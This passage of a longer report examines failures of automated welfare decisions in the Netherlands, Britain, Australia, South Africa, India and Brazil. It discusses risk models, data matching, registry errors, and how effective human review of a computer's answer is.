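The model had a minor role in these investigations. The junior minister told parliament in December 2021 that officials had not used it, but the ministry corrected this four months later. The accountancy firm PwC then found a few group investigations in which risk scores had played a part, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023). In one of them, officials investigated 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15. PwC could not trace every use because Toeslagen had not recorded every time staff shared scores.

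Toeslagen also selected unusually large awards for checking and kept a watch list of people whose every application or change went to an official. About half of the people in its register of fraud signals were on that list, and the ministry could not explain why some were included and others not.

Officials applied the same strict reading of the law whichever route a file took. The Antwerp summary traces this to Article 26 of the law on income-related benefits. Toeslagen believed the article prevented it from making repayments proportionate to the mistake, and the highest administrative court repeatedly agreed. A parent who appealed therefore had to persuade judges to abandon their own position. Only 206 of the 26,054 childcare reviews led to a court appeal.

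In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry, by the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, examined anti-fraud policy more widely. It concluded in February 2024 that the legislature, the judiciary and the executive, which includes the tax authority, had all been blind to people and the law.

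The model therefore explains only part of the scandal. It directed more of the strict reviews at poor, single and foreign parents, but the size of the debts came mainly from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

### Compensation and what remains to be done

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. By June 2021, about 42,000 people had come forward, including 19,000 who had already received compensation. At the minimum rate, those 19,000 payments come to €570 million, more than the €500 million fund the Antwerp summary mentions. If all 42,000 qualified, the minimum payments would total €1.26 billion. Parents with larger losses can receive more, so the full bill is higher.

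Redress was still under way at the end of 2024. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2025), a government progress report, lists the aims of redress as acknowledging the injustice, compensating families for mistakes and losses, and helping them to move on. The government had not decided whether to compensate people specifically because the model had selected them. Amnesty International had urged this in 2021 for those whose nationality had counted against them.

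The system of advances is still in place after the scandal. According to a paper from the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), final calculations across all benefits still lead to more than half a million large reclaims a year. As of 2026, the government is exploring whether to pay final amounts from the start. It also plans a new way of funding childcare that would make the separate benefit unnecessary.

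### Why the reviewers gave so little protection

Officials could dismiss the model's flag, but once they found a small fault, under the strict reading they had to take away the whole benefit. In the earlier example, a careful official who noticed the unpaid €100 would have created the €9,600 debt. A more thorough search could even make matters worse, because it was more likely to uncover a missing signature or a late payment.

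Hiring more reviewers would have exposed more families to this treatment, because Toeslagen set the number of cases by how many its officials could handle. The model stopped running in November 2019 because managers had moved the reviewers to a growing backlog of objections and complaints.

Toeslagen also had a financial reason to be strict. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud controls. The second parliamentary inquiry found that Toeslagen had built the model to find errors but had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. About one in ten of the people selected for childcare reviews that began with the model, 2,023 in total, were afterwards labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence.

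Officials' decisions then became training data. If an official stopped a benefit because a parent had not answered a letter, the case could enter the model as an example of an incorrect application. The software had no independent record of who was entitled to the benefit, so these examples could reflect officials' mistakes as well as parents'.

A reviewer looking at one file could not see that the model was selecting so many poor and foreign parents. Managers could have checked for this pattern, but the junior minister admitted in a November 2021 letter that their evaluations focused on technical performance, case handling and revenue. Staff examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores in late 2019, after an outside advisory committee asked for them, and the pattern was clear. They could have made the same comparison years earlier. Toeslagen's management did not approve a data protection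 impact assessment for the model until March 2021, after it had abandoned the model.

Outside bodies examined parts of the problem several times but did not stop it. The deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator in 2013. After Toeslagen explained it, he accepted that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in practice. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, and the director of Toeslagen did not correct that statement until April 2019. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, but Toeslagen went on applying the strict reading for another two years.

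## Why do such failures still happen in Britain and Australia?

Similar failures have continued since the official inquiries into Robodebt and the Dutch scandal. In 2025, Britain's tax authority stopped child benefit for thousands of eligible families after dropping a check that its pilot had relied on. Two Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled unemployment payments until July 2024 because nobody had properly compared their software with an amended law. Since November 2025, the Australian staff who assess older people for home care have had no power to correct the computer's result. A shortage of experienced staff clearly contributed only in the British case.

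### Flight records as evidence of moving abroad

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but some move abroad without telling HMRC, which may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC used data matching to look for these parents. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which compared them with airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.

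The Home Office warned that a match in travel data could not prove where someone lived. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip can appear to have left. Someone who flies out but returns by ferry or Channel Tunnel train can appear to still be abroad.

In the 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore checked the matches against payroll tax records before HMRC contacted anyone. If a claimant had kept working for a UK employer during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case. This took some judgement, because a person living abroad can still draw a British company pension or be a director of a British firm. The payroll check removed 12% of matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them to prove that they lived in the UK, and judged 61% of them ineligible.

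HMRC had planned to use experienced tax credits staff for the full rollout, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary workers. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operational and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process, so that it happened only after payments had stopped. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

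Two other changes made the problem worse. For people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, HMRC replaced a six-page letter with an untested 14-page one containing more than 70 questions. The Home Office data also covered absences over five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout began. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the parent's supposed absence.

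A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing, but it judged the scheme by the pilot's results. HMRC did not tell the board about the payroll change before final approval in July 2025, because it regarded the change as an internal matter. The rules did not clearly require HMRC to tell the board. The board therefore approved the rollout based on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to change.

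Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. It told the National Audit Office that this was not automated decision-making, because staff suspended each payment by hand. But those staff no longer checked payroll records first, so their involvement did little to protect eligible families from a bad match. Around 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people can fly out from a local airport and come back by road through Ireland, which leaves a record of their departure but not of their return.

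HMRC realised that something was wrong around mid-October, as calls increased and MPs raised cases, but it still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week. At the end of the month it stopped opening new ones and trained the new temporary staff to carry out a simplified payroll check. By mid-November HMRC had used this check to restore 5,327 payments. The temporary staff could evidently have done some version of it from the start. The simplified check was less rigorous and tended to favour the claimant, but that is tolerable in a check used to decide whose income to stop before anyone has asked them a question.

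### How many families lost payments wrongly?

The counts differ because only some include the people cleared by payroll records. These are the outcomes as of April 2026.

| Outcome | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
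| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

In the rollout, HMRC confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible through its enquiries and cleared another 5,327 from payroll records. All of them had already lost their payments, so HMRC had wrongly suspended 14,156 families, or 59% of the total. In the pilot, HMRC checked payroll records before suspending payments, so the 527 people cleared by that check never lost any money.

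The pilot's percentages also depend on which total is used. The 527 are 12% of the 4,262 matches the Home Office returned, but 13% of the 4,183 left after HMRC removed 79 for other reasons. The 2,245 ineligible claimants are 61% of the enquiries HMRC opened and 54% of the matches it investigated.

The National Audit Office cautions that the pilot and the rollout are hard to compare, so the fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% may not accurately measure how much worse the targeting became. During the rollout HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and it believes this explains the difference. Some people who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit that way. The error could also run in the other direction, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have been eligible. Payroll clearances alone do not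 account for the fall, because without them the ineligible share still drops from 61% in the pilot to 49% in the rollout.

Dropping the payroll check caused only part of the harm. Running the simplified version of the check at the start would have spared 5,327 families, 38% of those wrongly suspended. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments, many perhaps because they had no current UK payroll record. Self-employed people, for instance, do not appear in that system.

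The pilot had the same weakness. HMRC measured how well it found ineligible claims and gave much less attention to what happened to eligible families. Of the 3,656 families whose payments it suspended, 1,411 (39%) were eligible. HMRC considered this a good result because only about half of its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error, and it cited the pilot's higher rate to support suspending payments immediately. Its equality assessment described the effect on eligible families as a "small additional administrational burden".

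### Savings and the 2026 restart

HMRC estimates that the 23,794 enquiries saved £60 million before costs. It had expected to save £128 million from the first year and £366 million over five years. It had forecast a return of about £14 for every pound spent, whereas the government usually expects at least £3. As of June 2026 it had not worked out the revised costs, including the extra work of restoring payments and answering more than 22,500 calls.

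Compensation totalled £3,200, shared among 51 people. HMRC cites this and the low number of complaints as signs of limited harm, but neither measures harm well, because people had to seek redress and show a loss or distress. A family with two children receives £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates, so eight weeks without payment would leave it about £360 short. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but backdating does not help a family buy food in the meantime. HMRC could not say how long it took, on average, to restore a payment.

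HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. Staff now check payroll records first. Claimants have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything, and another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC has also cut the required evidence from four documents to two, added ferry and rail records, and removed Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland from the scheme. It capped new cases at 50 a week, with a separate team checking how staff handled every one, and raised the cap to 100 in the second half of April.

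The cap makes careful checking feasible, but it is far below the number of enquiries needed to meet the savings forecast. HMRC assumed it would find about 75,000 ineligible claims over five years, or 15,000 a year. Even if 61% of enquiries uncovered an ineligible claim, as in the pilot, HMRC would need to open roughly 470 a week. It plans to expand as experienced officers become available, so it will face the same pressure that led it to drop the payroll check in 2025.

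### The law changed, but the software did not

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or other required tasks, or apply for too few jobs. It applies fixed rules through a large, mostly automated computer system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how someone could lose their income.

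A person who misses a task without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can cope with the requirements, they enter the "penalty zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third cancels the payment. They must then wait four weeks and apply again. A jobseeker with a partner, who is paid A$715.10 a fortnight, loses A$1,430 over those four weeks.

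An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, looked at each case before a cancellation and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment automatically.

This matched the law until April 2022, when parliament changed the rule that the government "must" cancel payments to say that it "may" cancel them. Officials now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response when a person had no reasonable excuse. A memorandum explaining the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. The agencies did not change the software or their procedures. Officials never considered the new question, and the system kept cancelling payments as soon as they found that a person had no reasonable excuse.

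The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. Some of them might have lost their payments under a lawful process too, because an official could have considered their circumstances and still decided to cancel. By the time the Ombudsman's report came out, the government was reviewing each decision and had begun paying compensation.

A lack of staff is a poor explanation here. The 964 cancellations took place over about 117 weeks, or roughly eight a week for the whole country. An official was already examining each case, so asking one more question would have added little work.

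### Why quality checks missed the change

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the policy, thought the new wording would simply support what officials already did. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how far the process was automated, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the amendment would require. Nobody considered the legal effect of the change on automatic cancellations.

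Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law took effect. In April 2021 it noticed that "must" had been removed, asked what the change would mean, and told DEWR that it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that processes would stay the same. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Commonwealth Ombudsman any record of its own analysis.

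Both agencies checked the quality of decisions once the law was in force. Services Australia's reviewers checked whether legislation and policy supported decisions, but they assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so a cancellation looked correct if the file showed repeated failures and no reasonable excuse. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, the instructions that programmers turn into code. The Ombudsman could not establish that anyone had tested those rules against the Act.

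DEWR's staff did find two other errors, which kept 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty zone too long. In February 2024, routine checks revealed that the repairs had caused a third error, which affected 73 jobseekers. In all three cases, the software failed to do what DEWR intended. Checking for such failures could not expose the unlawful cancellations, because DEWR had intended them.

Outside lawyers finally noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024, but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused them in September, but concluded that by March it knew enough to act without delay. A pause would have postponed some lawful penalties, but waiting meant more people could lose four weeks' income under a process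 that was probably unlawful.

The pause also did not cover a separate provision, under which another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically. DEWR did not pause that provision until late September, and first briefed the Ombudsman in November 2024.

Parliament had tried to guard against this kind of failure. The same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and freedom from bias. DEWR drafted one but delayed adopting it after the Robodebt inquiry so that it would fit with planned government-wide rules. More than three years after the Act passed, DEWR still had no framework. The Ombudsman said DEWR could have adopted the draft and revised it later.

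DEWR accepted all the recommendations. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), it also accepted those addressed to it in a second report that December. The consulting firm Deloitte, which separately reviewed DEWR's computer system in 2025, could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

### Aged-care results that assessors cannot change

In aged care, the Australian government deliberately removed a human check. Assessors enter information about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Algorithms then determine the person's funding level and, for a home-care programme called Support at Home, how urgently they need help. On 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect, assessors lost the power to override these results. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that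 the government made this decision in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget.

In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had administered the tool unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). Assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. An aged-care assessor, unlike the officer who reviewed Deanna Amato's Robodebt file, may have met the person and understood their needs, but lacks the authority to act on that knowledge.

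The department defends its standard method on the grounds that money for aged care is limited and the method shares it out consistently and fairly. This argument is serious because two assessors can reach different conclusions about similar people, and when places are scarce, a generous decision for one person can mean a longer wait for someone else. But a consistent method can still contain a systemic error, such as leaving out something important about a person's condition.

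Accounts differ on how well the department tested the tool. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that the department never trialled the algorithm before introducing it. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to revise the funding algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because trialling the questions does not test the final method of turning answers into funding. The Ombudsman noted that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

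Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that the tool combines 11 separately validated instruments and that their errors compound. The errors need not compound, since an overestimate on one instrument can offset an underestimate on another. The article's stronger objection is that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people later need.

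The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how many people received a wrong one. He criticised the lack of any power to correct a bad result and the poor explanation of how the tool works. Those criticisms would stand even if errors were rare.

Requests for review give some evidence that the results can be wrong. According to Aged Care Guide, reviewers changed or set aside 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on (59%) and upheld the other 92. Another 215 people withdrew their requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% cannot be generalized to everyone assessed, because people are more likely to ask for a review when a result seems wrong. Estimating the overall error rate would require a random audit in which clinicians reassess people without seeing the tool's answer.

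The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed wrong results to the assessors. Assessors who enter wrong answers can cause a wrong result, and better training might reduce those errors. But training would not help when the assessor has entered everything accurately and the algorithm still gives too little support.

Outsiders have struggled to check the algorithm. The department published information about the funding calculation on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. He also found the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, and the other on a body to audit them.

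The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials who make aged-care decisions replace an algorithm's result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. An opposition bill to restore the override passed the Senate in 2026 but stalled, according to Aged Care Insite. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for the same change. The government instead expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

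## What happens when the registries are unreliable and officials are few?

When Britain's tax authority wrongly stopped child benefit in 2025, staff restored thousands of payments within weeks by checking payroll records. Agencies in South Africa, India and Brazil have also stopped or refused benefits because of database records. Those records are often out of date or belong to someone else, and some people have waited years for a correction.

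### How a record becomes a refusal

A social registry is a database that governments use to judge who may qualify for benefits. It links what families declare with other records of their income, property, vehicles, births and deaths. If all of a person's records carry the same identity number, software can link them exactly. Otherwise it has to compare names, addresses and dates of birth, which different offices may have recorded differently.

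The registry in Telangana, a state in southern India, uses a technique called entity resolution. The state has not disclosed the registry's exact design, but Amnesty International (2024) explains the technique. Telangana had more than 380 million records to link, or about 72 quadrillion possible pairs, so software of this type first discards pairs that obviously belong to different people. A machine-learning model then scores how alike the two records in each remaining pair are, and the software groups the records that seem to describe one person.

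Someone must choose how high two records must score to count as a match. Suppose the registry lists a Laxmi Devi, the vehicle database lists a Lakshmi Devi on the same street, and the pair scores 0.85. A cut-off of 0.8 links them. If they are the same woman, the state has found a car she did not declare. If they are neighbours, one of them now appears to own the other's car, and a fixed rule that excludes car owners will disqualify her. A cut-off of 0.9 prevents that mistake but misses real owners whose names clerks spelled differently in the two databases.

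People can also lose a benefit without any false match. A stale record may still list a job that ended last year, and a needed record may be missing. The Pulitzer Center's *Companies Gain, Elders Lose* (2025) describes Kanku Devi Bhil, a widow in Rajasthan who could not restart her pension. Nobody had obtained a death certificate when her husband died in 2018, so the state's family database still listed him. Magzter's *ONE ID MANY BENEFITS* reports that an office in Haryana issued a dead man's death certificate in the name of his living son. Better matching would not have helped the son, because the record was wrong.

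Even a low error rate affects many people when a registry covers a whole population. If software wrongly matches 0.1% of 10 million people, 10,000 of them have a false record. Linking more databases adds to the total, and Telangana's system consults as many as 30. If each had a 0.1% false-match rate and the errors were independent, about 3% of people (1 − 0.999³⁰), or roughly 296,000 out of 10 million, would have at least one false match. The real number of refusals would be lower, because errors fall repeatedly on people with common names and many false matches do no harm.

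Ten officers with 30 productive hours each a week would need 33 weeks to correct even the 10,000 at an hour apiece, so the last family would wait almost eight months.

### South Africa's bank and database checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to around 8 million people.

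In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the grant, Twala (2025) describes how the checks work. They match data using fixed rules. People must apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) looks for them in the government's population, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid databases. It also checks with their banks how much money they received that month, and anyone who received more than R624 is ineligible. If the two checks disagree, the bank's figure prevails.

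People stay on the databases after they have stopped earning or studying. The bank check counts every deposit, whatever it was for. If a woman earns R200 and her brother sends her R500 towards a funeral, the check counts R700 and she loses the grant for that month. The claimants in the case also complained that the check double-counted money passing between relatives.

The woman could appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations barred her from submitting any evidence she had not supplied with her application. The online form did not let her upload extra documents either, so she could not show what the R500 was for. The appeals process repeated the same checks, according to allAfrica (2026), and the claimants said 99% of appeals failed.

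Nobody has measured how many eligible people the checks exclude. The claimants cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team that suggested a 35% false-rejection rate, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the current rules and was based on the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and on how often people move in and out of work. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the drop is a poor measure of error because the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

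In January 2025 the High Court ruled that both checks were unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and Judge Twala called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. He ruled that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so the brother's R500 would not count. He also allowed people to apply in person and to submit new evidence on appeal. He ordered the government to plan increases to the grant and the income limit.

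Twala also found that the government was using the checks to exclude eligible people and save money. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million. The gap is good evidence of a financial motive, though it does not prove that officials designed the checks for that purpose. The Treasury maintained that the checks were meant to prevent fraud and waste.

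When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026, SASSA's lawyer argued that human processing for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", according to allAfrica's report *South Africa*. At five minutes per person each month, this processing would take about 9,600 officers. But the claimants wanted in-person applications only for the minority who cannot apply online. The lawyer accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people and said those people could appeal, although the government had already conceded in the High Court that the appeals process was too narrow.

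The Treasury has a better argument about the bank check itself. Without the check and the databases, SASSA would have to rely mostly on what applicants said about themselves, and the Treasury expects it would pay people who do not need the money. The claimants had offered a narrower remedy, in which SASSA would ignore bank results only until it had fixed the faults, but Twala struck down the regulation that authorises the check.

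Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the SRD grant to March 2028 and postponed a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Telangana's mistaken car owners

Telangana uses its registry, Samagra Vedika, to decide which families can hold a card for subsidised food. Families with a car do not qualify. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, describes what happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad.

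The state cancelled her card in 2016. Officials took years to deal with her renewal application and rejected it in 2021, because the software had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. With a charity's help, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the error but then said her family's income was too high, which the investigation found to be untrue. She was still waiting in January 2024.

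Officials were allowed to correct the result, but the rules required them to look at the software's answer first, then either follow it or give reasons and evidence for departing from it. Accepting a wrongful refusal therefore took less work than overriding it.

The state cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these cancellations, because the state did not start using it for food cards until 2016, as a pilot. In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered officials to verify the cancelled cards through field visits and, as The News Minute reported, said the state should have been more cautious. By July, 491,899 families had applied to get their cards back. Officials had approved 15,471 (7.5%) of the 205,734 applications they had processed. If they approved the rest at the same rate, about 37,000 applicant families would get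 a card back.

The state had put the rate of wrongly attributed cars and houses at under 5%. The 7.5% does not directly refute this, because it covers only families who reapplied and includes cards cancelled for other reasons. The 7.5% could also be too low if officials continued to trust the software over the applicant.

Amnesty International spent a year trying to test the system from outside. The state would not release the code, so researchers planned to feed invented records into a commercial product from the same supplier, Posidex. The product cost too much, and they never completed the audit.

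### Pensioners recorded as dead

Haryana, in northern India, gives each family a number that links its members' records. The Haryana Assembly's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023), a written answer from the chief minister, lists the sources used to check income, including tax returns, government payrolls, crop sales and electricity use. A committee of five local people can also estimate a family's income. Each member makes a separate estimate, and "logic-based artificial intelligence" produces the final figure by a method the government has not explained.

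The Haryana Assembly published a second answer under the same title, giving the number of pensions stopped because of the registry. The Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports a further figure that the chief minister gave in August 2023.

| Benefit | Stopped | Later restored or found eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Ration cards, December 2022 | 960,235 | 130,068 (14%) |
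| All pensions, 2022 to 18 February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 (65%) |
| Old-age pensions, reported in August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 (70%) |

These official figures are hard to reconcile. The answer about ration cards also put the number of pensions withheld since May 2022 at only 21,034. The ration card percentage probably understates the error rate, because officials reissued cards only to families who asked, and the count came soon after the cancellations.

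One district, Yamunanagar, accounts for half of the restored pensions. Officials there withheld 35,535 pensions in 2022–23 and restored 92% of them. Officials in the other districts restored about half of the pensions they had withheld. Such a large cluster looks like a systemic error in one batch of data, although the government did not explain it.

Some people lost their pensions because the registry listed them as dead. Ram Chander and his wife Ompati, both 60, learned in March 2022 that this had happened to them. They swore an affidavit that they were alive. In July officials corrected the family registry, but a second government database still listed them as dead. A local data-entry operator could submit a correction, but the district office had to approve it, and did so only after the couple appeared in person. Their payments resumed after about six months. The family of Dhuli Chand,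 aged 102, visited district offices at least ten times before he led a mock wedding procession through the town to prove he was alive.

Basic checks on the data would have prevented some errors. The registry recorded that a widow's nine-year-old granddaughter earned 600,000 rupees a year, and officials stopped the widow's pension. A rule that flagged large salaries for young children would have caught the error.

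Neighbouring Rajasthan cancelled about 1.3 million of its roughly 9 million pensions in 2023–24 on the grounds that the recipients had died or moved away. Many had done neither, but there is no reliable count of the mistakes. Officials said automated processes produced 95% of the death findings. Village offices could not reopen a cancelled pension and sent people to the state capital, Jaipur, sometimes more than 200 km away.

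Sangri Devi, who is 81 and visually impaired, went without her pension of 750 rupees a month for two and a half years because the state had recorded her as dead. She lost about 22,500 rupees. The state used to limit arrears to 12 months, which would have let her recover only 9,000 rupees. After protests, officials agreed to pay up to 36 months of arrears and to require a field check before cancelling a pension over a data mismatch.

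### Brazil's comparison of staff and software

In Brazil, federal auditors compared automated refusals with those made by staff at the INSS, the national social security agency. The news agency Folhapress reports that 13.2% of staff refusals in 2023 were wrong, as were 10.94% of automated refusals from January to May 2024. The auditors examined refused claims, so the rates do not apply to all applications (Correio da Manhã, 2025). The auditor in charge of the case considered both rates unacceptably high.

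Automation has only a narrow advantage in the comparison, and even that is uncertain because the periods differ and the software may have received the simpler claims.

The INSS's own auditors examined 261 automated refusals and found one likely cause of the software's mistakes. In 110 of them, the applicant's answers on the form conflicted with the attached documents or the agency's records, and the auditors partly blamed the way the form requested information. An official who noticed such a conflict could have asked the applicant about it, but the software refused the claim. CGU, the federal government's internal auditor, also linked automation to a rise in refusals and warned that new refusal rules carried a high risk of wrong decisions.

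In 2023 public defenders complained that the INSS would not reopen these refusals to correct them. Applicants had to wait 30 days and apply again, or go to court. Reapplying is much quicker than getting a correction in India, but the new application could be refused under the same rule.

### Do speed and less corruption justify the errors?

Automation helped South Africa set up a new grant during a pandemic and pay more than 16 million people in its early stages. In Rajasthan, where families used to keep receiving food and pensions for dead relatives, the pension system now receives notice of a death as soon as the certificate goes online. But Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that Brazil's auditors found automation had only partly met its goals, which included shorter queues.

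Governments also argue that software is harder to bribe. A senior Telangana official said the old in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. A former pensions director in Rajasthan said village workers' political loyalties made their reports unreliable. These are reasonable concerns, and an accurate registry could protect people whom a local official dislikes.

The new systems also have costs. An activist in Rajasthan recalled postmen asking for 10 or 20 rupees to deliver a pension in cash, but Sangri Devi's family paid a kiosk 260 rupees for her annual online verification, about a third of a month's pension. She lost her whole pension when she was falsely recorded as dead. In Telangana, a family the software had wrongly excluded bought subsidised rice at a higher price from dealers who had diverted it. Stricter checks on who holds a card do not stop dealers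 from diverting rice.

Claims about savings need particular care, because a wrongly cancelled pension saves as much money as a correctly cancelled one. Rajasthan declared 290,000 pensioners dead in 2015–16 and said it had saved 6 billion rupees. Reporters then went door to door in 28 districts and found that most of the "dead" people they checked were alive. A state official said that an office in Delhi still asks every month how many fake beneficiaries his department has removed.

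Fraud can be rarer than matching errors. When Rajasthan searched its 9 million pensioners for people who had altered their birth dates to qualify, it found seven or eight people. A check with a 0.1% false-match rate would wrongly flag about 9,000 people in a search of that size.

### Are these failures different from those in richer countries?

As in Robodebt, the basic mistake is that an agency treats a discrepancy between records as proof and leaves the person to disprove it. The use of machine learning does not distinguish the two groups of countries either. According to Amnesty International, Serbia and Jordan built their social registries without it, and Serbia's registry still created new barriers for people claiming benefits.

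Correcting an error takes a far larger share of a poor family's money than of a richer family's. A missed payment can mean less food, and travelling to the right office can cost as much as the benefit itself. Some claimants have no phone to receive a security code, and others have fingerprints too worn for a scanner to read.

The available evidence also differs. Deanna Amato's bank and employer could show what she had earned, but Neni Devi Jangid, a pensioner in Rajasthan, has five identity documents that give different birth years between 1944 and 1953. India made birth registration compulsory only in 1969, so an official in Jaipur may have no reliable document to consult, however much time he has for the case.

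A village official can often check whether a record is right by visiting the person. Until recently, Rajasthan's system made little use of such visits. Pani Devi, an elected village head, said she could do almost nothing about a cancelled pension "even if the person making a true claim stood before us". The state has since let village and block officers reopen cancelled pensions and confirm deaths at a public village meeting, where neighbours can contradict an official who lies.

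## Can an official who sees the computer's answer catch its mistakes?

Officials catch some of a computer's mistakes, and they seem to do best when they have evidence that the computer lacks. A village officer in Rajasthan who visits a pensioner listed as dead can see that the record is wrong. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania, who had a family's records and a caller's account of what was happening, often resisted faulty risk scores. Many reviewers have only the computer's answer and the data behind it. In online experiments, people in that position let biased advice change their decisions.

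### Experiments with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in a study for the European Commission, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done many sums or repaid a large share of the loan.

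One group of 460 participants decided without a model's help. Another 474 saw grades from what the researchers called a fair machine-learning model, which ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw grades from a model that used both characteristics and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This tendency to discount a computer's advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, is the opposite of automation bias.

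Even this weak influence changed who succeeded. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model turned it into a preference for men. So people can distrust a computer in general and still fail to correct a specific fault in it.

The experiment's design gave participants little reason to correct the discriminatory model. Most would have earned more by always following either model, and nobody lost money by discriminating. They also saw the same facts about each applicant that the discriminatory model used, so they had no separate evidence against its grades. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and a human decision-maker do not remove bias, but weaker evidence on whether an official can recognise a wrong answer.

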